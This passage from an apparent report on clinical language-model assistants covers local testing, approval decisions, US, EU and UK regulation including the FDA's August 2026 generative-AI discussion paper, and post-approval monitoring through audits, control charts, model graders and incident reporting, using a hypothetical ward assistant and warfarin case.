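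- In May, the team found that a search could fail partway through and leave Scout to answer without evidence. It moved the evidence check to just before the final answer and added two tests that run before every release.

The team caught the dose error before that prompt went into clinical use, and no affected output entered a patient's chart. But hundreds of people were already using Scout with their own prompts. Yeh and colleagues say they lacked a complete record of incidents, so it isn't clear whether the same error had occurred elsewhere.

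Finding the source of a failure helps the committee decide what to do about it. *CLR-voyance* (2026) describes a five-month pilot of note drafting in which the team separated failures caused by the input data, the prompts and the model itself. After the team fixed the data and prompts, the model still consistently failed on the parts of notes that needed the most reasoning, so the final system lets clinicians assign those parts to a separate reasoning model. If the ward assistant omits something because it didn't read a letter, the vendor may be able to fix the problem within weeks. The fix may take longer if the model reads the letter but doesn't connect warfarin with the antibiotic.

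### The silent run

A silent run can show how much the gaps in live records matter. Suppose 2% of past records lack a creatinine result, but 30% of live records lack one at six in the morning because the laboratory hasn't finished. If the assistant fails to flag 10% of these gaps, the share of drafts with an unflagged gap rises from 0.2% on past records to 3% on live records at that hour.

At 20 drafts a day, the ward assistant would produce 560 drafts in four weeks. Clinicians could read every draft for a patient who takes warfarin or has no kidney test result, plus a random sample of the rest. Sometimes a draft will identify a danger that the ward has missed, so the committee should decide in advance when a reviewer must alert the patient's doctor.

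Detailed results from silent runs of language-model tools are harder to find than results from pilots. Korom and colleagues describe a silent mode that Penda Health built into AI Consult, its tool for clinics in Nairobi. For clinicians in the comparison group, the tool ran in the background and logged the alerts they would have seen, so Penda could compare these with the alerts in the group using the tool. Penda also kept improving AI Consult during an initial period of live use, before the main evaluation. A hospital that makes such changes should repeat any test the changes could affect.

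*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends silent runs for high-risk uses when a full trial isn't feasible. If the hospital plans to use a model grader to hold back bad drafts, it should run the grader silently too, as *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* suggests.

### Is a local review of every tool worth the cost?

The argument for local review is that good results at one hospital may not carry over to another. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, describe a single-centre trial in which AI reduced the share of stomach tumours and precancerous growths that endoscopists missed from 27.3% to 6.1%. A later trial with 29,514 participants at 24 hospitals found no significant improvement in detection (1.42% with AI and 1.25% without). The trials measured different outcomes and tested systems that read images,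 so they are only indirect evidence about language models. The problems at Stanford and Duke are more relevant because they involved the retrieval of patient data and the wording of local notes.

The argument against local testing is that many hospitals lack the resources for it. Hussein and colleagues found that governance frameworks tend to assume the staff and expertise of a large academic centre. They propose a five-level scale that lets a hospital set goals to match its resources. Small local tests are also poor at finding rare failures. If twenty hospitals each contributed 60 suitable patients to a shared test, the combined 1,200 would be enough to detect failures that any one hospital would probably miss.

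One risk of shared testing is that a poor central review can affect every hospital that relies on it. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* (2026), doctors who use AI scribes argue that the most serious finding in Ontario was that the purchasing agency relied on vendors' information without independent verification. Shared results also go out of date. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) notes that Ontario's findings apply to tools in use through summer 2025, and that accuracy can change as products do.

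It would be sensible for an independent group to test each major version for omissions, responses to decisive changes, bias and security, and publish the results by sub-task. Each hospital would then test what depends on its own systems and staff. For the ward assistant, the hospital would check that the warfarin letter reaches the model, that kidney results arrive in time and that doctors catch planted errors. A tool that only explains medical terms might need no local test.

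### Approve, restrict, defer or refuse

The committee can approve the assistant if it stays within every cap, meets every minimum, and the remaining risks in the hazard log are acceptable. The committee should defer the decision when someone can fix a problem and the hospital can test the fix on new patients. It should refuse approval when the failures are serious and no available control would reduce them enough. Ngwu adds practical reasons to delay, such as uncertainty about who will receive the output or a lack of staff to act on it.

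Restricted approval works only if the hospital can enforce the restriction. After the 12 missed clotting tests, the committee might consider excluding everyone who takes warfarin. But the woman's warfarin appears only in a letter, so software that checks the drug chart would not exclude her. Limiting the assistant to summaries would be easier to enforce, although the doctor would still need to check the drug list. The committee could also defer approval while the hospital adds a clotting-test prompt to its prescribing system, then test the assistant and the prompt together. But the prompt would work only for patients whose warfarin is recorded in that system.

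If the committee does approve the assistant, its record should be specific enough for someone else to reproduce the setup it tested.

| Item | Possible entry for the ward assistant |
|---|---|
| Version | Product release, underlying model and the date of each |
| Settings | Built-in instructions, temperature, data sources, how far back the record search goes, and the time the assistant runs |
| Users and patients | Trained doctors on two general medical wards; adult inpatients who are not pregnant |
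| Prohibited uses | Chemotherapy doses, resuscitation decisions and direct advice to patients |
| Conditions | A pharmacist reconciles each patient's drugs from all sources before a doctor signs the first plan |
| Evidence | Test results, hazard log, safety case and any risks the committee accepted |
| Owner | A named senior doctor with authority to pause the assistant |
| Expiry | Twelve months, or earlier if an event reopens the review |

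The settings matter because a change made for other reasons can affect safety. Between May and July 2026, Duke phased out Scout's option to search a patient's whole history and offered a two-year window instead. The median cost of a request was $1.51 when it searched the whole history and $0.13 with a 30-day window. Users can still search further back by entering dates, but the ward assistant prepares its drafts automatically, so a two-year limit could hide the woman's penicillin reaction if it appeared only in a note from before then.

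The committee should reopen the review after any serious incident and after changes such as a new model, revised instructions, a different data source, use on another ward, or a new function like queuing orders. The amount of retesting can match the change. After a small change to the instructions, the hospital might repeat only the 30 decisive-change pairs and the capped criteria. A new model could behave differently on any sub-task, so it should go through the full set of tests again. Alarm thresholds for monitoring belong in a separate plan.

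## What do regulators ask for?

In the United States, whether a regulator examines the ward assistant before it is sold depends on whether it counts as a medical device. A vendor can often design an assistant so that it doesn't, so a hospital committee can't assume that a regulator has examined it.

### When an assistant is a medical device in the United States

In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), FDA guidance revised in January, explains how the agency currently interprets that exclusion. To be excluded, software must meet all four criteria, which are summarised by CITI Program, a training provider. The table applies them to the ward assistant.

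| Criterion | How the ward assistant could meet it | What could make it a device |
|---|---|---|
| It does not analyse medical images or signals | It reads the radiologist's written report | It interprets the chest X-ray or heart tracing itself |
| It works with medical information, such as patient data and trusted references | It uses notes, results and guidelines | It bases advice on inputs that nobody has validated |
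| It supports a professional's decision without driving it | It offers the ward doctor options | It advises the patient directly |
| The professional can check the basis of its advice | It links each recommendation to a source | It recommends a drug without explaining why |

An assistant that drafts one plan would normally fail the third criterion because it gives a single recommendation. Since January, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA has not enforced the device rules against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria. Several antibiotics might suit the woman with pneumonia, so a draft that names only levofloxacin may not qualify for this exception. A vendor could add a second antibiotic to every draft, which might keep the product outside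 FDA oversight without making the advice safer.

The agency also stopped treating support for "time-critical decision making" as a feature that makes software a device, according to the National Law Review, so the urgency of treating pneumonia doesn't by itself make the assistant a device. But in an example from AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, software that estimates future cardiovascular risk from established clinical data can go unregulated, while software that predicts an imminent event can't. By the same reasoning, warning that the woman will need intensive care tonight could make that function of the assistant a device.

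The fourth criterion is that a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying primarily on it, as Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* explains. It requires only that clinicians be able to check, and the studies with planted errors found that doctors often don't. It also does little about omissions. If a plan leaves out clotting tests, it contains no recommendation about them for a clinician to review. An assistant could therefore meet all four criteria and still make many errors of omission, which made up most of the severe failures in NOHARM.

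A vendor that concludes its product meets the criteria can sell it without asking the FDA. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools now on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". The committee should ask for the vendor's written reasoning about each function, but a legal conclusion that the product is "not a device" isn't evidence of how well the assistant works.

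### European and British law

EU law has no matching exclusion for advice that a doctor can check. Software that a company intends for diagnosis or treatment is generally a medical device. If it informs diagnostic or treatment decisions, it usually needs an assessment by an independent organisation, called a notified body, before sale. The ward assistant would very probably need this assessment.

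The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already cover. The later date applies to medical devices, and device law continues to apply to them until then.

In the United Kingdom, software with a medical purpose also comes under medical device law, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces. NHS organisations must take the hazard-log standards into account.

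### Has the FDA authorised any assistant of this kind?

In September 2026 a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI.

UpDoc, prescription software that helps adults manage their insulin, seems to contradict this. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025, according to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026). Its maker describes it as the first cleared device with language models that talk to patients. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains that the model only handles the conversation. A fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose under a treatment plan set by the patient's own doctor, and the FDA put the app in the same category as drug dose calculators. Perhaps the department counts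 only devices in which the generative model produces the clinical output. Either way, the clearance is a poor precedent for the ward assistant, whose language model drafts the clinical advice.

Vendors may also advertise a Breakthrough designation, which the FDA gives to some promising devices for serious conditions to speed up their development and review. The designation does not mean the FDA has cleared or approved the product. Mondaq lists two designations from 2026 for tools that draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to check: Cognita Chest X-Ray in March and Aidoc's First Read in June.

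The FDA's TEMPO pilot allows participating companies to treat patients without premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. When a vendor mentions the FDA, the committee should ask for the clearance number and the exact use it covers.

### The discussion paper of August 2026

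On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, its most detailed account so far of how it might regulate devices that use generative AI. The paper sets no requirements. The FDA states in the introduction that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't address whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper discusses. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* argues that the approach would almost certainly need new legislation.

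Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, says the goal is formal guidance. That may take a while. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

The paper rates the risk of each function on two axes. The first is what the function does and how independently, from giving information to acting alone, and it resembles the levels of autonomy that Ye and colleagues use. The second is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. This accounts for the harm that a tool can do even with little autonomy, for example by omitting warfarin from a drug list.

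The rating can also depend on the user. WSGR, a law firm, reports that information can carry significant risk if the user can't judge whether it is correct, and that the same output may be riskier for a generalist than for a specialist. Both points apply to a junior doctor on a general ward who hasn't read the family doctor's letter.

The evidence required before approval and the monitoring required afterwards could both increase with risk, but as Covington notes, the paper doesn't set the amount of either for any part of the grid. It also doesn't connect the grid to the three existing classes of medical device or settle which functions count as devices.

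### Assessing software like a doctor

In its approach to evidence before approval, the FDA drew on how doctors earn their credentials. An assistant has too many possible inputs and outputs to test them all, and the paper notes that "clinicians are not evaluated through exhaustive testing of every scenario they may encounter". An assistant would instead go through two stages of evaluation.

The first, benchmarking, would use reusable tests in three areas, which WSGR describes as safety (avoiding dangerous behaviour), clinical proficiency (being able to do the device's task) and generalisability (still performing across the conditions it will meet in practice). Devices that plan and carry out several steps on their own would face extra tests. Whether omissions count towards safety or proficiency would matter a lot, because an average could hide an omitted clotting test that lowers only the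 proficiency score, whereas a safety test could treat it as a critical failure.

The company would have to test the finished device, including its instructions, search system and interface, because results for the underlying model are unlikely to be enough. GPT-5.4 and the clinical product built on it differed by 11 points, which supports testing the product itself. Published tests can leak into training data, and the FDA asks whether independent organisations could keep private test sets and run part of the assessment. That would also help small hospitals that can't afford to repeat the assessment themselves.

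The second stage, clinical confirmation, would examine how the device performs in real or realistic use. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists possible methods, including tests on past patient data, silent runs, clinicians' judgements and randomised trials. The company would choose a method to suit the risk and would justify its choice.

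The FDA asks whether it should sometimes assess the clinician and the device together, and whether the right comparison is the care a patient would otherwise get, such as unaided judgement, a delayed specialist review or nothing. A hospital committee faces the same open questions. In the NOHARM trial, physicians with AI did worse than many models working alone, so testing only the assistant could overstate the quality of the plans that clinicians sign.

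The FDA is considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more monitoring after approval, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). This is the most contentious idea. It could be reasonable for failures that someone would notice on the ward and report. It is much riskier for omissions, which doctors and model graders both tend to miss, because monitoring can't make up for weak evidence before approval if it can't detect the failure.

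### Disagreement in the comments

The FDA received more than 500 comments offering competing advice, according to *GenAI* by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) gives a business view that draws on device makers, model developers and health systems.

The Chamber supports using the two axes to guide risk management and the choice of evidence, but not as a new way to classify devices. It wants objective criteria and worked examples, because companies might otherwise describe similar products differently and FDA reviewers would have no common standard. It also warns against abrupt boundaries between categories, because manufacturers would design around the boundary instead of the risk. The added second antibiotic would be an example. But objective criteria tend to create boundaries.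 The Chamber proposes that requirements rise gradually with risk, but someone would still have to decide how steeply.

The Chamber also objects to the word "competency", which could suggest that a system has general, human-like ability. It prefers tests of specific tasks, such as developing an assessment, recognising when to escalate a case and responding to new information. It asks the FDA to count harm from sending people to care they don't need, as well as from failing to send people who do need it.

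Before the paper came out, the American Medical Association (AMA) issued a statement calling for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. Few commenters would oppose that, but it is harder to decide who must keep checking a product after hospitals start using it. An earlier FDA consultation on monitoring AI devices drew more than 100 comments. MedTech Dive found that medical groups wanted manufacturers to be responsible for reporting, patients wanted stronger reporting, and device companies wanted the FDA to use its existing rules.

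Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, divides responsibility similarly to the medical groups. She told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working well, which in her experience is "not always happening", and that hospitals should vet the tools and use them responsibly. She considers current monitoring standards too loose and welcomed the paper's attention to them.

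Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not a company markets them for health. Stricter rules for medical devices would not help a patient or doctor who types symptoms into a general chatbot.

### Is a doctor's exam a sound model?

The comparison with doctors justifies testing an assistant on a sample of cases and then monitoring its work. It is a weaker reason to infer that the assistant will handle untested tasks.

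Examiners can make that inference about doctors because human abilities tend to go together. A doctor who can apply a pneumonia score correctly will usually notice when a test result it needs is missing. In tests by Watanabe and colleagues, GPT-5.2 applied clinical scores well to complete cases, so it would have passed an exam made up only of such cases. With a basic prompt, however, it seldom recognised when a missing item left the result undetermined.

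Doctors also have different blind spots. Suppose 5% of doctors don't know that clarithromycin strengthens the effect of warfarin. On a ward with 40 doctors, about two will miss the interaction, and a colleague or pharmacist may correct them. Suppose instead that any given assistant has a 5% chance of the same gap. The expected number of bad plans is the same, but if the hospital's assistant has the gap, every relevant draft will be wrong, both there and at every other hospital that uses the product.

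A general exam can easily miss such a gap because few randomly chosen cases would test the interaction. Targeted cases would be much more likely to expose it, but examiners have to know which interactions to test.

In other ways software is easier to assess than a doctor, and a correction can reach every hospital at once. A regulator can test it on thousands of cases, repeat the test after every update, and run the same case ten times. No licensing board could do this with a person, so a regulator that copied the length of a medical exam would give up one of the main advantages of testing software. Clinicians still have to write and check the answers, which limits how large the tests can get.

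The FDA's proposal could accommodate these differences. Its generalisability tests might expose uneven ability, and clinical confirmation might reveal problems that no exam covered. Much depends on how endpoints and sample sizes are chosen, which the agency has left open. A single pass mark for "clinical proficiency" would have the same problem as the aggregate score. The task-specific tests that the Chamber wants could help avoid this.

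## What should be monitored after approval?

The committee approves one setup, but the model, the hospital's systems, its patients and its doctors' habits can all change afterwards. Monitoring has to detect changes that make the assistant worse. It also has to find failures that the tests before approval missed, which often takes different methods.

### What can change after launch

The vendor may revise or replace the underlying model. Holly Wiberg, an operations researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, says in TechTarget's *Addressing concerns regarding health AI use in 2026* that products built on language models are revised often. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, point out that a hospital may not always know when this happens.

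The assistant's behaviour can also drift, or change over time, while the model stays the same. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists other sources of drift, including the retrieval system, the software tools the model uses, and the rules for what it refuses to do.

As a patient's record grows, a fixed retrieval setting can start to leave out documents that the model used to receive. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a teaching hospital in Brussels, that receives only the ten most recent documents when it draws on records from other providers. Under such a limit, the letter that mentions the woman's warfarin could reach the model at one admission but not at the next, because newer letters have arrived.

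Monitoring should also cover changes elsewhere in the hospital. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists new devices, coding systems and data from other software among the things that can alter a model's behaviour. For example, if the laboratory renamed its creatinine field, the ward assistant's software might insert "creatinine: not found" for every patient. The mix of patients may also change when a new ward starts using the assistant or a flu epidemic begins.

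Staff also find new uses for a tool. Radiotherapy doctors in the Brussels pilot quickly developed their own prompts and shared them informally. Kellogg and colleagues warn that people may develop such uses privately and never report them, so nobody monitors them. Doctors may also start to read drafts less carefully after months without an obvious error.

### Monitoring inherited from predictive models

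Kellogg and colleagues argue that hospitals have inherited their monitoring methods from predictive models. Developers train each of these models for a single task, such as warning of sepsis, on data from a defined population. The model becomes less accurate as patients come to differ from that population. It makes sense to monitor each model separately and to watch for differences between current patients and the training data.

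Developers don't train a general language model for one clinical task in one group of patients, so hospitals have no such group to compare their own patients with. Kellogg and colleagues conclude that hospitals can't assume the model's performance will decline as their patients change. Its performance varies instead with its instructions, the setting and developments in medical knowledge. Hospitals also use the same model for many tasks, so checking each task separately is expensive and can miss a weakness that affects several of them.

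One proposal is capability-based monitoring, which groups tasks by the ability they depend on, such as summarising or extracting information. In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses one model to write hospital summaries, consultation notes and discharge instructions. Each task produces only a few reports of missing information. By combining the reports, the hospital finds that the model leaves things out when its input exceeds a certain length, and it fixes all three tasks by shortening the input.

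The proposal rests on argument, and there is not yet evidence that it catches more failures in practice. An assistant's performance may not inevitably decline, but a change in patients can still expose a weakness, for instance if more of them take ten or more drugs. Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk uses will probably still need their own monitoring. The ward assistant is such a use, because a general measure of summarising would reveal little about how it handles clotting tests.

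Ko (2026), in *From principles to practice*, similarly distinguishes predictive from generative AI. For predictive models, Ko emphasises drift, the number of alerts and the accuracy of the estimated risks. For generative models, Ko's list includes version management, links from each statement to its source, human checking, and limits on what the system may write into the record.

### Which evidence can reveal an omission?

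A hospital can learn about the assistant's performance in several ways, but most of them depend on someone noticing the failure.

| Source | Omissions it can reveal |
|---|---|
| User reports | Those the doctor notices and takes the time to report |
| Edits to drafts | Those the doctor notices and fills in |
| Random expert audits | Any the auditors recognise, provided they list what the plan needs before reading it |
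| Repeated fixed test cases | Those in the answer key, when the model or its instructions cause them |
| Model graders | Some, but the tested graders miss most |
| Patient outcomes | Those that lead to recognisable harm, often late |

### User reports at the Brussels hospital

The Brussels deployment shows how quickly user feedback can decline. The assistant runs inside the hospital's record system and lets users rate each answer, choose a reason and add a comment. In a one-month pilot, 28 senior physicians rated 47 of 815 answers, or 5.8%. The hospital then opened the assistant to all its physicians, nurses and students. Between May and October 2025, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations but submitted only 190 ratings, for fewer than 1% of the answers.

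Negative ratings fell from 2.7% of answers in the pilot to about 0.5% in routine use. Griot and colleagues suggest that the pilot's volunteers were more engaged and knew they were being observed. Busy clinicians also have little reason to rate an answer that is good enough. The drop in negative ratings therefore doesn't show by itself that the assistant improved.

Omission was the most common reason for a negative rating in the pilot, chosen in six of the 16 cases where the physician gave a reason. Only one physician chose hallucination, meaning invented content. Users therefore reported some omissions, but several comments concerned facts the physician already knew, such as the name of the family doctor or a tumour marker measured every three months for years. A doctor who has never read the letter about warfarin can't report its omission.

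The reports were still useful. One led the team to pathology results that the hospital's data interface had not indexed correctly, a fault that could have affected many patients. The comments were more informative than the ratings. For example, one physician gave a positive rating but complained that the assistant had not copied a surgical procedure accurately. Griot and colleagues conclude that hospitals may also need to sample conversations systematically or use automated checks.

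### Edits and overrides

Doctors' edits to the assistant's drafts provide evidence about its performance without giving doctors extra work. Luckraj, a former chief medical officer at Healthdirect Australia, told Pulse+IT that feedback from clinicians who overrode an AI triage tool was among the most valuable safeguards at a national virtual care service.

The number of corrections is hard to interpret because it depends on both the error rate and the catch rate. If 6% of drafts contain a serious error and doctors catch a third of them, doctors correct a serious error in 2% of drafts. If the error rate doubles to 12% and doctors catch only a sixth of the errors, they still correct 2%. A steady correction rate could hide a large decline in both the assistant's accuracy and the doctors' review. Repeating the planted-error exercise once or twice a year would help separate the two rates.

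What clinicians add to drafts reveals more about omissions than the total number of edits does. A hospital can also look for tests and drug changes that staff ordered within two days of a draft that didn't mention them. If a pharmacist keeps ordering clotting tests on the second day, the drafts probably omit them and the doctors probably don't notice. Some of these orders will be responses to new information, so clinicians need to read a sample.

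### Random audits, and how long they take to detect a change

In a random audit, clinicians read drafts whether or not anyone has complained. Random selection lets them estimate the failure rate across all drafts. Before they see each draft, they should list the critical actions from the record.

Suppose the ward assistant has spread to five wards and writes 100 drafts a day. Each week, clinicians audit 50 drafts, one per patient, and normally find a serious failure in 4% of them. Many factories use a three-sigma rule to decide when a count is unusually high. The alarm limit is the expected count plus three standard deviations:

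limit = n × p + 3 × √(n × p × (1 − p)) = 2 + 3 × √1.92 ≈ 6.2

Here n is the number of drafts and p is the normal failure rate. The rule therefore raises an alarm when the clinicians find seven or more failures in one week.

If the failure rate doubles to 8%, the expected weekly count of failures rises from two to four. The chance of finding at least seven in a given week is about 10%, so the alarm would take about ten weeks on average to go off. In that time the assistant would write about 7,000 drafts, of which 560 would contain a serious failure. If doctors catch a third of these, they would sign about 370 drafts that still contain one.

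A lower limit would detect the change sooner but cause more false alarms. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is better at detecting small increases that persist over several weeks. In the version below, clinicians add each week's failures to a running total and subtract three. The total never goes below zero, and the alarm sounds when it reaches six.

| Rule | Average time to a false alarm at 4% | Average time to an alarm at 8% |
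|---|---|---|
| Seven or more failures in a week | 277 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Six or more failures in a week | 69 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Five or more failures in a week | 20 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Running total reaches six | About 500 weeks | 6 weeks |

The running total gives fewer false alarms than the three-sigma rule and detects the doubled rate about four weeks sooner. The hospital should choose its rule based on how many flawed drafts it can tolerate before an alarm and how many false alarms its staff can investigate. At ten minutes a draft, the audit already takes more than eight hours of clinicians' time a week.

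Pooling results, as Kellogg and colleagues propose, can shorten the delay. If three tasks each have a weekly audit of 50 outputs and the failure rate doubles in all of them, a three-sigma rule on the combined count detects the change in about three weeks instead of ten. If the rate doubles in only one task, detection from the combined count takes more than 30 weeks. A hospital that pools its results should therefore also keep a separate chart for each high-risk task.

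Rare but dangerous failures need targeted audits. If patients stay five days on average, the five wards admit about 140 a week, and about seven of those might start an interacting antibiotic while taking warfarin. A random audit of 50 patients would include only two or three of them. If the assistant begins to miss one clotting test in five, a reviewer who reads all seven plans has a 79% chance of finding a missed test in the first week.

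Monitoring should also separate results by ward and patient group. Baydili and colleagues warn that a system can stay accurate overall while getting worse in one hospital or for one group of patients. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration in hospitals*, a systematic review, cites a voice-based system that completed 94% of its questions about daily activities but fewer than 10% of those about treatments.

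### Detecting changes nobody expected

An audit chart tracks only the failures that someone chose to count. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulty of choosing what to measure in advance. A narrow measure, such as the share of drafts that mention clotting tests, detects the expected change quickly but can miss others. Measuring something broader, such as the drafts' overall similarity to older ones, detects more kinds of change, but more slowly.

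Their method starts with a calibration set, a sample of texts from before any change. Before each new text arrives, the software uses the earlier ones to update its prediction of how new texts might differ, and places an imaginary bet on that prediction. The bet wins if the new text shows the predicted difference more strongly than the calibration set does. The software raises an alarm once its winnings pass a threshold. If nothing has changed, the bets aren't expected to make a profit, which limits false alarms.

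Adaptive monitors detected changes faster than fixed ones at the same false-alarm rate in tests on three real datasets, one from a clinical AI scribe. As few as 30 calibration texts were enough to control false alarms in the experiments, but the mathematical guarantee holds only as the calibration set becomes large.

For a hospital, the main limitation of monitoring drafts for changes in the text is that a change may be harmless. A flu epidemic, for example, would appropriately change the drafts. The method might also never raise an alarm about an assistant that has omitted clotting tests since launch, because nothing has changed. It could show clinicians where to look, but they would still have to judge the drafts.

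### Repeated fixed test cases

Testing each new version on a fixed set of cases can detect a faulty one before it reaches patients. Suppose a hospital keeps 200 past records, each with a list of critical actions, and the current version fails on eight of them. A new version fails on the same eight and on eight more. If the two versions were equally good, the probability that all eight changed results would be worse is less than 1%. The same doubling of the failure rate, from 4% to 8%, would take about ten weeks to trigger the three-sigma rule.

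The hospital should also run the cases every week, in case the vendor makes an unannounced change. The cases can reveal omissions because clinicians have already written down what each plan needs. But in these tests the software reads saved records, so they won't reveal a fault in the live data feed. To help test the feed, the hospital could add an invented patient to the live record system, with warfarin mentioned only in a letter. The hospital should replace some cases each year, since guidelines change and a vendor that sees the cases could tune the product to them.

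The Brussels hospital tests each new model on MedQA and on its own standard tasks. The local tasks are probably more useful, because MedQA is saturated. If a model passes, a group of experienced physicians tries it in real clinical work for a fixed period, and the hospital then releases it to everyone or rejects it. During this trial, the hospital can find problems that testing missed while few people depend on the model.

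### Model graders

A model grader can read every draft, but the number of flags is a poor estimate of the number of omissions. The one-request grader tested by Fox and colleagues detected 36.9% of omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes. If 150 of 1,000 notes omitted something important, a grader with those rates would flag about 108 notes, of which about 53 would be complete, and would miss about 95 of the 150 with omissions.

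| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission | 55 | 95 | 150 |
| Complete notes | 53 | 797 | 850 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

Kellogg and colleagues recommend that models screen all the output and people review the flagged cases. Here, the reviewers would read 108 flagged notes, confirm 55 omissions and never see the other 95. The hospital should therefore have them also read a random sample of unflagged notes. About 11% of unflagged notes contain an omission, so a sample of 100 would reveal about 11.

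If the hospital knows the grader's error rates, it can estimate the true rate from the flags:

omission rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (10.8% − 6.2%) ÷ (36.9% − 6.2%), or 15%. But the grader can change too. If its false-alarm rate rises to 10% and nobody notices, it will flag about 140 notes, and the formula will give an omission rate of 26% even though the assistant's drafts are no different.

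A hospital therefore has to monitor the grader separately, using the hospital's own drafts. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* recommends logs, version tracking and repeated validation, and notes that most evidence for these graders comes from past cases rather than live care. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) suggests recalibrating graders periodically, for example every quarter, and holding a formal review if people overrule more than 15% of a grader's verdicts. The proposed threshold works only if people also check the drafts the grader passes.

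### Patient outcomes

Outcomes matter most, but they change slowly and have many causes. Suppose 365 patients a year on the five wards start an antibiotic that interacts with the warfarin they take, and 2% of them have a serious bleed. If missed clotting tests doubled that risk, expected bleeds would rise from about seven to about 15 a year. The hospital could need many months to distinguish that rise from chance, and it would still have to find the cause.

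Working backwards from individual events is quicker. Whenever a patient on warfarin has a serious bleed or a dangerously abnormal clotting result, a pharmacist can check whether the assistant's draft included a request for the test. This can reveal an omission that the doctor, the auditors and the grader all missed. It finds only omissions that are followed by such an event, so it can supplement the audit but not replace it.

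### How much monitoring hospitals do

Many hospitals do much less than this. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration in hospitals* cites a national sample of US hospitals in which 58.1% monitored AI after introducing it in 2024. Most of the hospitals that monitored it did not continuously check for drift.

Checks before launch seem more common than checks after it. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* describes interviews with 27 US healthcare leaders in May and June 2026. Of the organisations that had introduced third-party AI, 92% said they had evaluated it, though only 44% of the leaders had a dedicated testing environment. The samples are too different to show how much checking drops after launch, and the leaders meant different things by "validation".

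In *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (November 2026), Yesil writes that a review of 12 studies of clinical AI found none that reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the tool after launch, although nearly all the projects had involved doctors during development and testing. Yesil doesn't name the review, so the claim is hard to check. A study may also leave out monitoring that the hospital did carry out. The figure is therefore weak evidence for Yesil's broader claim that oversight ends when the software goes live.

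Resources explain part of the problem. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, a study by Nong and colleagues found that local evaluation of predictive tools was more common in hospitals that had high operating margins or belonged to a larger system. Hospitals also have little guidance on when to act. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, calls for researchers to move from arguing that monitoring is desirable to finding out which measures should trigger action.

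### Incident reports from many hospitals

A hospital may see a rare failure only once and treat it as bad luck. Shared reports can show that the same failure happened elsewhere. ECRI, a US patient safety nonprofit, has extended its network for reporting medical device problems to cover AI and has begun receiving reports, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026).

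On 18 November 2026, ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, also announced an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use. ECRI is looking for US hospitals to take part. Schabacker gave no timetable, contract value or list of hospitals, so we can't yet tell how much the project will contribute. It covers only AI-enabled devices, which may not include the ward assistant.

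Reporting networks have the same weakness as the rating buttons in Brussels, since someone must recognise a failure before reporting it. Calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how many drafts each product generated. Kellogg and colleagues suggest that hospitals use standard logs and share their monitoring results, which would help provide that number. A useful report would include the product version, the relevant inputs, the draft, the doctor's changes and the outcome, with the patient's identity removed.

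### Who may suspend the assistant?

*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) finds that hospitals and vendors don't always make clear who is responsible for monitoring and correcting clinical AI. This could delay a correction when the committee isn't available, such as overnight. Health Data Management separates three decisions that need an owner: overriding one output, suspending the tool across a unit, and bringing it back into use.

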